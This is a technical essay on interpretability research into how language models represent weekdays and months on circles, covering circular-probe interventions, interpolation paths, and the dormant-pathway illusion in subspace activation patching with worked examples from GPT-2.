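A rotation also assumes that the days are evenly spaced. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, where even spacing would give 51. With gaps in that range, a rotation of two sevenths of a circle lands at most 17 degrees from the correct day, which is still the closest one.

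Rotating by an angle is different from setting an angle, although the literature uses "rotation" for both. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) controls behaviours such as refusal by what it calls rotating activations within a two-dimensional subspace. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) writes the operation as

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_{\parallel} + \lVert\mathbf{h}_{\parallel}\rVert\,(\cos\theta\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{d}_2),$$

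where $\mathbf{h}_{\parallel}$ is the part of $\mathbf{h}$ in the plane and $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are the plane's axes. This keeps the length of the in-plane part but gives every activation the same angle $\theta$, whatever its angle was before. On a weekday circle, it would turn all seven days into one. The sycophancy paper reports that this works for a two-way behaviour like refusal but is insufficient for the range between sycophancy and honesty.

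An even simpler method is to add a fixed vector, as *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) does to the activations of input tokens in weekday, month and clock problems. Unlike a rotation, which can move every day forward by two, a fixed vector can do so for only one day. The vector from Tuesday to Thursday, about (−1.52, −0.35), moves Tuesday exactly to Thursday, but adding it to Friday gives (−2.43, −0.78), which is two and a half radii from the centre and still closest to Friday.

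### Straight lines and curves

Researchers often move an activation gradually and watch how the output changes. The standard method is to mix two activations, $(1-t)\,\mathbf{h}_0 + t\,\mathbf{h}_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. If both activations lie on a circle, this path is a straight line through the interior. Halfway between Monday (1, 0) and Thursday (−0.90, 0.43) is the point (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre. For two points on a circle of radius one, the midpoint's distance from the centre is the cosine of half the angle between them, which gives 0.90 for neighbouring days and 0.62 for days two places apart.

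The straight path also passes quickly through the days in between. Monday is the closest day for the first 36 per cent of the way, Tuesday and Wednesday for 14 per cent each, and Thursday for the rest. On a path that followed the arc at constant speed, Tuesday and Wednesday would each be closest for a third of the way.

One can follow a curve through the days instead. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reduce the activations to 64 principal components, average them for each answer, and fit a smooth curve through the averages. Let $s$ be the function that turns a position $u$ on the curve into an activation. The path is then

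$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big),$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two endpoints. On a perfect circle with the angle as its position, this traces the same arc as a rotation. The fitted curve can also handle uneven gaps and bends out of the plane, but each step replaces the whole activation, so it is no longer an intervention on a plane. It also assumes that the stretches between the days are places the model can make sense of. Wurgaft and colleagues found that probability moved through neighbouring days in order along the curve, while on the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours.

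### The circular-probe intervention

Engels and colleagues set a point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. They used two prompts:

- "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is"
- "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is"

The weekday task has 49 prompts, one for each combination of a starting day and a duration of one to seven days. The month task has 144, combining twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. Engels and colleagues counted the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 weekday prompts and 143 month prompts right. GPT-2 got 10 month prompts right, when guessing would get about 12, so they didn't test it further. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B failed at the same arithmetic when it was written without days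 or months, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

The weekday errors follow a pattern, which matters because the intervention experiments include the prompts that the models get wrong. Mistral's answer was one day too early in 13 of its 18 mistakes, and it got every prompt with a seven-day duration wrong. Llama answered "Tuesday" or "Thursday" in 18 of its 20 mistakes.

At each layer, the intervention on the token that names the day works as follows:

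1. Record the activation $\mathbf{h}_j$ at that token for every prompt $j$, and find the top five principal components. These form the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{W}$.
2. Number the days from 0 to 6, give day $\alpha$ the point $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = (\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$, and fit a circular probe $\mathbf{P}$ (two rows, five columns) by least squares, so that $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_j$ comes close to $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha_j)$.
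3. Pick a new starting day $\alpha'$ and calculate $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')$ from its number alone. No activation from a source prompt enters the calculation.
4. Build an activation for which the probe returns this point and which is otherwise average, put it in place of the original, and run the remaining layers.

The circle for the months of the year has twelve points. Restricting the probe to five components limits overfitting, because with 49 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a probe on the full activations could fit the circle perfectly even with shuffled labels.

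The paper prints the formula for the last step as

$$\mathbf{h}^{*} = \bar{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{P}^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\big),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation and $\mathbf{P}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\mathbf{P}$, which turns a point in the plane back into five component values. As printed, the formula subtracts a vector of 4,096 numbers from a vector of two. The quantity to subtract is the point that the probe returns for the average activation, which the formula leaves implicit:

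$$\mathbf{h}^{*} = \bar{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{P}^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\bar{\mathbf{h}}\big).$$

This version produces the intended result. Since $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^\top$ and $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^{+}$ are identity matrices, applying the probe to $\mathbf{h}^{*}$ gives $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\bar{\mathbf{h}} + \mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, which equals $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')$. Subtracting the average from the activations before fitting the probe makes the extra term $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ zero.

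### What averaging the rest does

The formula for $\mathbf{h}^{*}$ does not include the original activation $\mathbf{h}_j$. At a given layer, the weekday experiment therefore uses only seven different vectors, one for each new starting day, and the base prompt affects the result only through the other token positions.

With all other dimensions set to an average, only the position in the plane distinguishes one starting day from another at that token. If one changed Tuesday to Thursday in the plane but left the other dimensions alone, they might also encode Tuesday, and later layers would then receive both days. A weak effect could then mean either that the model doesn't use the plane or that the Tuesday information in the other dimensions outweighed the change.

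Engels and colleagues wrote in the first version of *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that the model may use other subspaces in alternative pathways, so they had reason to expect a second copy. A later version states that the model does use them, and that changing the circle alone had a weaker effect on the logits. So the averaging removes information that the model would otherwise use.

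The intervention also removes more than the original day. In "Two days from Monday is", the duration comes before the day, so the activation at "Monday" can already contain information about the duration. Engels and colleagues note that much of the linear structure they saw at this token was due to the duration. After the intervention, the model has to get the duration from other positions. If it normally starts combining the day and the duration at the day token, the intervention erases that partial result. The new activation may also be unlike any the model computes for a real prompt, because a real activation is never average in every dimension outside one plane.

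### Results by layer

For each prompt, the researchers tried all the other starting days or months, for a total of 49 × 6 = 294 patches for weekdays and 144 × 11 = 1,584 for months. (The paper describes these as alternative durations, but the formula changes the starting day, so this is presumably a slip.) Their score is the average logit difference between the original correct answer and the new one, so a negative score means the new answer has the higher logit on average.

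The circle intervention was compared with three baselines: replacing the whole activation at the day token with the one from a source prompt, replacing only its top five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. Using the average removes the old day without supplying a new one, so it shows how much of the effect comes from deletion.

In the early layers, the circle intervention had almost the same effect as the whole-state patch in both models and on both tasks, though the result was clearer for weekdays than for months. It also often beat the patch of five principal components, even though the circle's plane lies inside the space of those components. The larger patch should therefore carry over everything the smaller one does, but the two methods treat the remaining dimensions differently. The five-component patch leaves them as they were in the base prompt,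 while the circle intervention sets them to their average values. The circle intervention probably did better because the original day is also represented outside the five components and shifts the answer back toward that day unless it is removed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that two dimensions hold more information about the day than five.

The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17. Separate patching experiments suggest that the model first processes the day and the duration at their own tokens, then a few attention heads copy the day to the last token, where MLP layers work out the answer. This would explain the decline, since changing the day at its original token makes little difference after it has been copied.

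Engels and colleagues put 96 per cent error bars on these averages, treating the 294 or 1,584 values as a sample. The bars are probably too narrow because the values are not independent. They come from far fewer prompts and only seven or twelve different vectors per layer. Each task was also worded in only one way, so the bars can't show how much the effect would vary with phrasing.

### A plane found without labels

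The circular probe is fitted to labelled prompts from the same task, so it might pick up directions that help to decode the day only in these 49 prompts. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday intervention in a plane they had found earlier by clustering the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder. They had trained the autoencoder on Mistral's layer 8 activations for over a billion tokens of general text. When they projected the activations from the weekday prompts into this plane, the days again formed a circle. They then fitted a circular probe within the plane, so they used the labels only to place the days on the circle and not to choose the plane.

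| Where the researchers fitted the probe at layer 8 | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principal components of the weekday prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Autoencoder plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the autoencoder plane did slightly worse than the plane fitted to the task. At layer 6, the autoencoder plane had a larger effect than it did at layer 8, while the fitted plane left the old and new answers about level. Neighbouring layers usually represent things similarly, so a plane that the model really uses should still work two layers away. Engels and colleagues take the result as a hint that the autoencoder found "more 'true' (or at least more robust) features".

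The second half of that phrase is easier to defend. A probe can pick directions that cancel noise at one layer, as in the example $(x+n, n)$. The noise may look different two layers earlier, which would explain the failure at layer 6 without showing which plane the model reads at layer 8. The comparison also covers only one model, one task and layers 6 to 10. It does show that the intervention's success doesn't depend on choosing the plane from the weekday prompts.

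### Sweeping radius and angle

The interventions so far put activations at one of seven points, so they cannot show what happens elsewhere in the plane. For layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues replaced $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')$ with $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$ and tried 21 radii from 0 to 2, with 100 angles at each radius. They repeated this for durations of two, three, four and five days, and coloured each point by the weekday with the highest logit.

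A map like this can show how later layers use the plane. If they relied on a single direction, the colours would form parallel stripes, because moving at right angles to that direction would change nothing. If each day were a small region around its usual point, the colours would be erratic away from the seven points. If the angle encodes the day, the map divides into seven wedges that meet at the centre, because the answer depends on the angle and not on the distance from the centre. Making the duration one day longer then moves each wedge's answer on by a day but leaves the wedges in place. Engels and colleagues concluded from their maps that Mistral uses the circle as a multidimensional representation, with the day encoded in the angle.

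The later layers can produce wedges with an ordinary linear readout of the plane, as long as it uses both dimensions. Suppose each day $k$ has its own direction in the plane, at angle $\theta_k$, and its score is the activation's coordinate along that direction, $r\cos(\theta-\theta_k)$. At any radius above zero, the day closest in angle has the highest score, so the region where each day scores highest is a wedge.

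The maps also show only which day the model ranks highest. They don't show whether doubling the radius makes the model much more confident, or whether the answer shifts gradually or all at once at the border between two wedges. Later work supports the separation of angle and radius, though not all of it concerns weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found that the regions where small changes have the least effect on later layers extend outwards from each day like spokes, which fits the idea that distance from the centre matters less than direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, for steering in general, the angle controls the intended change in meaning, while the radius can determine whether the model remains usable under strong steering.

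### Which claim the results support

The experiments used one prompt template per task. They support the claim that a position in a two-dimensional plane, at the day or month token in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, is enough to shift the model towards the answer for a chosen starting day or month if the rest of the activation there is average. This claim is narrower than "Yes, the circle is causal!", which is how Engels and colleagues summarised the interventions on their conference poster.

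This falls short of the intervention-based definition in the paper's own appendix, which requires a swap to work every time while the rest of the base activation stays in place. The experiments replace the rest with its average and report a mean logit difference, which can be clearly negative even if a fair number of patches fail.

These interventions also don't show that the model depends on the plane. Testing that would require removing the plane's content and leaving everything else intact. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does something close to this in Mistral-7B, using subspaces found by a different kind of autoencoder. Removing the part of the activation in the weekday subspace cut the total probability of weekday names from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent, and removing the month subspace cut that of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent.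 These drops are large, but about half of the probability remained, and the experiment measured the probability of any weekday or month name, not of the correct one.

The evidence for the calendar order is also indirect. The researchers imposed that order when they fitted the probe, and none of the three baselines uses a scrambled order. With five dimensions, a probe might fit a wrong order of the seven days fairly well, and it would be useful to know how much intervening with such a circle could change the answer.

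Finally, the intervention changes the starting day before the model adds the duration. Once "Tuesday" has become "Thursday", the model could reach Saturday by moving further around the circle, looking up a stored fact about Thursday, or converting the day into a number and adding two.

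## How can a patch work through a pathway the model does not normally use?

Engels and colleagues judged the weekday plane by how the model's answer changed when they moved the activation within it. DAS trains subspaces to meet much the same criterion. Makelov and colleagues show that a subspace can meet this criterion through a pathway that carries no signal in normal runs. They derive the effect with linear algebra and find it in two sizes of GPT-2.

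### Disconnected and dormant directions

A patch along a single direction can change the answer as intended only if that direction has two properties. The base and source activations must differ along it, or the patch replaces a number with itself. The later layers must also respond to it, or the new number has no effect. A direction that carries the feature in normal runs has both properties, but a mixture of two unrelated directions can also have both if the activations differ along one and the later layers respond to the other.

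Makelov and colleagues define these two ingredients for subspaces in general. Let $\mathcal{M}(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal{M}_{U\leftarrow u}(x)$ be its output when we set the activation's component in a subspace $U$ to the value $u$. Let $u_y$ be the value of that component on another prompt $y$.

- $U$ is causally disconnected if $\mathcal{M}_{U\leftarrow u}(x)=\mathcal{M}(x)$ for every $u$, so that nothing we put there affects the output.
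- $U$ is dormant if $\mathcal{M}_{U\leftarrow u_y}(x)\approx\mathcal{M}(x)$ for almost all pairs of prompts in the data, but some other value would change the output substantially.

Directions in the kernel of an MLP's output matrix are causally disconnected on every prompt, but whether a direction is dormant depends on the prompts. A direction that hardly varies across weekday questions may vary a lot in other text.

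Now take a disconnected direction $\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}}$ along which the source exceeds the base by $\Delta$, and a dormant direction $\mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}}$ at right angles to it, along which the two prompts agree. Their equal-weight sum, scaled to length one, is

$$\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}}\big).$$

Along $\mathbf{v}$, the source exceeds the base by $\Delta/\sqrt{2}$, and all of this difference comes from the disconnected direction. The patch adds that amount times $\mathbf{v}$ to the base activation:

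$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}}.$$

The $\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}}$ term has no effect on the output. The $\mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}}$ term pushes the activation away from the value that both prompts share, and later layers respond to that change. Patching along either direction alone would not affect the output, because later layers receive nothing from $\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}}$ and the prompts don't differ along $\mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}}$.

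The patch moves the activation furthest along the dormant direction when the two weights are equal. If the weights are $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, the movement is $\Delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which peaks at $\Delta/2$ when $\alpha$ is 45 degrees and is only $0.32\,\Delta$ at 20 degrees. A search that rewards large changes in the output therefore favours mixing the two directions about equally, and nothing in the loss penalises this.

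### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns its input. It multiplies a number $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. It then multiplies these by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adds the products, which gives $0 + 0 + x = x$.

The hidden unit $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ copies the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. The unit $h_2$ has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant. In a language model, $h_1$ and $h_2$ together would be like an MLP layer that contributes nothing to the task, and $h_3$ would be like the residual stream that bypasses it.

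If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source's coordinate along it is 3.54 and the base's is 0.71, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes $2\times2 + 1 = 5$.

| What we copy from the source | Hidden state | Output |
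|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The coordinate along the mixed direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The outputs alone don't distinguish the patch along the mixed direction from a patch of $h_3$. The two patches give the same output for any pair of inputs, because patching from $x'$ into $x$ along the mixed direction gives $2(x'-x)/2 + x = x'$. This depends on the output weight of 2, which makes up for the dormant unit changing by only half of $x'-x$. With a weight of 1, the output in this example would be 3.

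The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. Copying both units in full transfers everything that the mixed direction could, but the effect disappears. The full copy sets $h_2$ to its source value of zero, so the dormant unit stays dormant. Only the narrower patch changes the two units together, which turns a difference in $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$.

### The same construction with a circle

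The toy network passes on one number, but representing weekdays on a circle takes two. The following illustration therefore extends the construction to a plane. It does not describe any model researchers have examined.

Suppose an MLP's hidden layer contains a disconnected plane in which the days form a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) as before. The layer also has a separate dormant plane, where the activation's coordinates are (0, 0) on every prompt. The model's weekday information bypasses this MLP in the residual stream, where each day has the same coordinates as in the disconnected plane. Later layers add twice the dormant plane's coordinates to that point, which changes nothing in normal runs.

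The diagonal plane pairs each axis of the disconnected plane, $\mathbf{e}_1, \mathbf{e}_2$, with one axis of the dormant plane, $\mathbf{f}_1, \mathbf{f}_2$, so its two directions are $(\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{f}_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}$. By the same calculation as before, a patch along this plane shifts the coordinates in each original plane by half of the circle's displacement. From Monday to Thursday the displacement is (−1.90, 0.43), so the coordinates in the dormant plane go from (0, 0) to (−0.95, 0.22). The later layers double this and add it to the Monday point from the residual stream, which gives the Thursday point. The same happens for every pair of days.

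The diagonal plane would also pass the other tests that researchers have used on weekday circles:

- Projected onto it, the seven days form a circle in calendar order with a radius of 0.71, so a plot looks right and a circular probe fits perfectly.
- Rotating the activation in this plane by two sevenths of a turn moves the answer on by two days.
- If one sweeps the radius and angle while leaving the rest of the activation in place, the answers form seven wedges around the centre.

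Yet this imaginary model doesn't normally use the plane to get the weekday. An orderly response to interventions across a whole circle therefore doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, although such a response might seem much harder to produce by accident than a single successful swap.

Makelov and colleagues' condition for higher dimensions covers this case. It requires the patched subspace to line up well enough with both a disconnected subspace that tracks the feature and a dormant subspace that can produce the desired effect. Their own construction is simpler and adds directions along which the prompts barely differ to the mixed direction above. These extra directions hardly change the patch, so patching the larger subspace has nearly the same effect as patching the single direction. This shows that using a larger subspace doesn't eliminate dormant pathways, but it doesn't show that trained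 models contain a pair of planes like the one above.

### Splitting a subspace to test it

If a patch works by mixing, taking the mixture apart should destroy its effect. In the hidden layer of an MLP this is easy to do, because everything the layer contributes to the model goes through the output matrix $W_{out}$. Makelov and colleagues project the patched direction onto the kernel of that matrix. The projection is its disconnected part, and what is left over is its output-relevant part. They then compare three things:

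1. the effect of patching along the original direction,
2. the effect of patching along the output-relevant part alone,
3. how far apart the base and source prompts lie along each of the two parts.

If the direction carries the feature, removing the disconnected part should barely change the patch's effect, since that part cannot influence the output. If the direction relies on a dormant pathway, the output-relevant part should have little effect by itself, and the prompts should differ mainly along the disconnected part. In the toy network, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the layer under test, the output-relevant part is $h_2$, and patching it leaves the output at 1.

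For a subspace of several dimensions, we split each basis vector in two and patch the larger subspace that all the pieces span. For the diagonal plane, this means patching the disconnected and dormant planes in full. This sets the dormant plane to the source's value of (0, 0), so the answer stays at Monday.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues ran this test on a task in which GPT-2 Small reads a text such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already traced how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). In their account, four attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or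 second in the opening sentence. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to attend to the other name and copy that name to the output.

The position signal has two possible values, so one direction could plausibly encode it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for such a direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP at the last token. This MLP lies between the heads that produce the signal and the heads that use it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

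For the evaluation, the researchers paired prompts that differ only in the order of the names. "Mary" is the right answer to both, so a successful patch makes the model answer incorrectly. Suppose the source has "Mary and John" and the base has "John and Mary". In the source, the signal steers attention away from the second name, John. When patched into the base, it steers attention away from Mary, because she is now the second name.

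The metric is the fractional logit difference decrease. If $d$ is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, it is

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{unpatched}}},$$

averaged over prompts. Zero means that the patch did nothing, 100 per cent means that it brought the two names level, and anything above that means that the repeated name now leads. A negative value means that the patch made the model favour the correct name more strongly. The researchers also counted how often the patch changed the prediction to the repeated name.

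They trained the direction on several hundred pairs and tested it on prompts with different names, objects, places and sentence templates, so simple overfitting can't explain the results. The table also includes a direction trained in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What the researchers patched | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
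| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: its output-relevant part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: its output-relevant part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP shows the same pattern as the toy network. The average logit difference on the test prompts is about 3.3. For a prompt with that value, patching along the learned direction would lower the difference to 1.8, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, would raise it to 3.6. Patching only the output-relevant part of the direction would lower it only to 2.9.

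That last figure shows that the output-relevant part isn't completely dormant, since patching it alone has some effect. To estimate how much it contributes to the original patch, suppose that the effect is proportional to how far the patch moves the activation along the output-relevant part. Makelov and colleagues report that this part of the learned direction has a length of about 0.75 and the disconnected part a length of about 0.65. In the original patch, variation in the output-relevant part then produces only $0.75^2$, or 56 per cent, of the effect it has when that part is patched alone. That is about 8 of the 46.7 percentage points. The remaining 39 or so come from variation in the disconnected part, which has no influence on the output in a normal run.

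The theory predicts 0.71 for both lengths. A random direction in this layer would have a length of about 0.87 in the kernel and 0.50 outside it, because the kernel takes up three quarters of the dimensions. Training therefore produced a mixture close to the one that moves a dormant direction furthest.

Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction to which the name-copying heads in layers 9 and 10 are most sensitive. Without a patch, this contribution differs only slightly between the two name orders, but patching makes the difference large and reverses its sign.

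The patch changed only 4.2 per cent of the predictions, so the experiment shows that a dormant pathway can shift the model's preference but not that it can reliably change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that no single component should be expected to change the answer, because four heads produce the position signal and mainly three use it. They add that three components with an effect of this size would change it. This is a fair defence of the metric, and a researcher who found such a direction without knowing the circuit would probably include the MLP in it.

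The same thing happened in larger subspaces. A 100-dimensional subspace trained in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62 per cent and changed 13 per cent of the predictions. When Makelov and colleagues split each of its basis vectors and patched the resulting 200 dimensions, the figures fell to 17 and 2 per cent. Splitting made little difference to a 100-dimensional subspace in the residual stream, where the reduction in logit difference went from 190 to 200 per cent and the share of changed predictions from 89 to 86 per cent. These results show that the splitting test works in many dimensions, as it would need to for a plane of weekdays, but the feature still has only two values, so they don't demonstrate the problem for a circular feature.

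### A direction that passed the test

The direction in the residual stream, unlike the one in the MLP, shows that DAS can also find something the model uses. Removing the disconnected part of this direction reduces the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, and patching the whole activation has a similar effect, at 123.6 per cent.

"Disconnected" needs a different meaning here, since Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that no later component uses. They defined it using three of the name-copying heads instead. Each head multiplies the residual stream by a query matrix to determine where it attends, and the three matrices together respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions. The researchers treated the other 576 dimensions as disconnected. This is an approximation, since the supposedly disconnected part still has an effect of 13.9 per cent in the table,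 presumably through other heads.

They backed up the result with evidence that doesn't rely on the patch's effect on the answer:

- They calculated the gradient of the three heads' attention, which gives the direction in the residual stream that most shifts attention from one name to the other. The learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along the gradient direction itself reduced the logit difference by 111.5 per cent.
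- They measured what each attention head and MLP in layers 5 to 8 adds along the learned direction. Only the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal added different amounts for the two name orders. The layer 8 MLP did not.
- They looked at ordinary web text and found examples in which the direction was active at words that precede a repeated name. These are selected samples, so they count for less than the other two checks.

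Together, these checks follow the signal from the components that produce it to those that use it. They were possible because earlier work had already identified both sets of components. For a newly discovered plane in a large model, a researcher would have to identify them first.

The size of an effect can't replace such checks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in both places, so a larger effect than a whole-state patch doesn't by itself show that a pathway is dormant. The checks also don't establish what a subspace means. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace that seemed to encode whether a sum is correct and could steer wrong answers towards right ones, but a probe could decode only the model's own prediction from it.

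Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream rather than in individual components. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the stream at that position, so no signal there can bypass the patch site, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. In the conference version of their paper, they also conclude that the patched directions cannot be dormant. That seems too strong to me. The toy network's three hidden units are also the only route from input to output, yet the mixed direction still works there, because a subspace patch overwrites only part of the site and leaves the rest of the route intact. In a reply to the paper, Wu and colleagues argue that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

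The residual stream offers practical protection because it has few or no exactly disconnected directions. Engels and colleagues made their weekday interventions there, so this problem is less likely to affect their results than those of a search in an MLP, but they didn't run a test that rules it out.

### Why MLP layers are exposed

Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways in many MLP layers. They consider the common case where an early component adds a feature to the residual stream along some direction $\mathbf{r}$, a later component uses it, and an MLP layer unrelated to the task lies between them. Most tasks that researchers have traced involve only a few of a model's components, so there should be many such layers, and each is likely to contain both ingredients of a dormant pathway.

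A dormant direction exists if the MLP could write along $\mathbf{r}$. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output matrix $W_{out}$ has full rank, so it can produce any vector in the residual stream. Some hidden direction $\mathbf{u}$ therefore satisfies $W_{out}\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{r}$, and one can choose $\mathbf{u}$ orthogonal to the kernel of $W_{out}$. If the layer takes no part in the task, the hidden activation should hardly vary along $\mathbf{u}$ when the feature changes.

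A disconnected direction can track the feature only if the MLP's hidden activations retain information about it. The MLP's input, the residual stream, contains the feature, and the matrix that maps this input to the hidden layer has full rank, so that step loses nothing. The non-linear function that follows could destroy the information, so Makelov and colleagues tested whether it does in GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. They picked random directions in the residual stream and used a linear map to predict the stream's coordinate along them from the MLP's hidden activations. On average, the map explained 71 per cent of the variance on new data. They also added or subtracted a small vector before the MLP and trained a classifier on the hidden activations to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 87 per cent of the time when the vector was a hundredth as long as the activation,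 and 83 per cent when it was a thousandth.

The information must also remain in the kernel after the non-linear function. To check this, the researchers took differences between activations and compared their inner products before the function with those after it, once projected onto the kernel. A linear fit explained about 80 per cent or more of the variance in every layer except the lowest. They also prove that if this linear relation were exact, any two groups of activations that a flat boundary can separate before the function would remain separable in the kernel.

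For a weekday circle, the recovery of coordinates is more relevant than the classifier, because a position on a circle consists of two continuous values. The 71 per cent recovery suggests that an MLP's hidden layer would contain a somewhat noisy copy of any circle in the residual stream. Because three quarters of the hidden dimensions are in the kernel, much of that copy could easily be disconnected from the MLP's output.

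The argument does not depend on what the MLP has learned, so a patch in an MLP with random weights should work just as well. To test this, Makelov and colleagues gave a random MLP the same input as the one in layer 8 and trained a direction in its hidden layer with DAS. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random one. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the real MLP. The success of the original patch therefore depends more on the layer's position in the model than on what the layer computes.

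Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is heuristic, and they demonstrated the effect in only two tasks. They argue that the search would succeed in nearly all MLP layers between two communicating components, and that it would be surprising if all of these layers took part in the task. They don't claim that every such layer is irrelevant.

### Facts and rank-one edits

The other task is factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model recalls correctly and trained directions in the MLP layers to swap the answers, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effects were stronger than in the name task, and the patches often changed the answer outright. The effects again vanished when they kept only the output-relevant part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP layer did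 almost nothing. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and 0.4 with the output-relevant part. Because they fitted each direction to one pair of facts, these results show how easily DAS can find a dormant pathway for one swap, but not that one direction would work for many facts.

This also helps explain why ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts in a model's weights, succeeds even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found. ROME makes a rank-one edit, which adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to an MLP's output matrix: $W_{out}' = W_{out} + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^\top$. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ there is a rank-one edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. This edit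 uses $\mathbf{a} = \big((\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)\,W_{out}\mathbf{v}$ and any $\mathbf{b}$ with $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} = 1$. Conversely, they closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with an intervention on a single direction, which lost practically all of its effect without its disconnected part. An edit can thus create a working route through a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model had stored the fact, though this is not a defect in the edit, since its purpose is to change the model.

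## Is the dormant pathway an illusion or a real part of the model?

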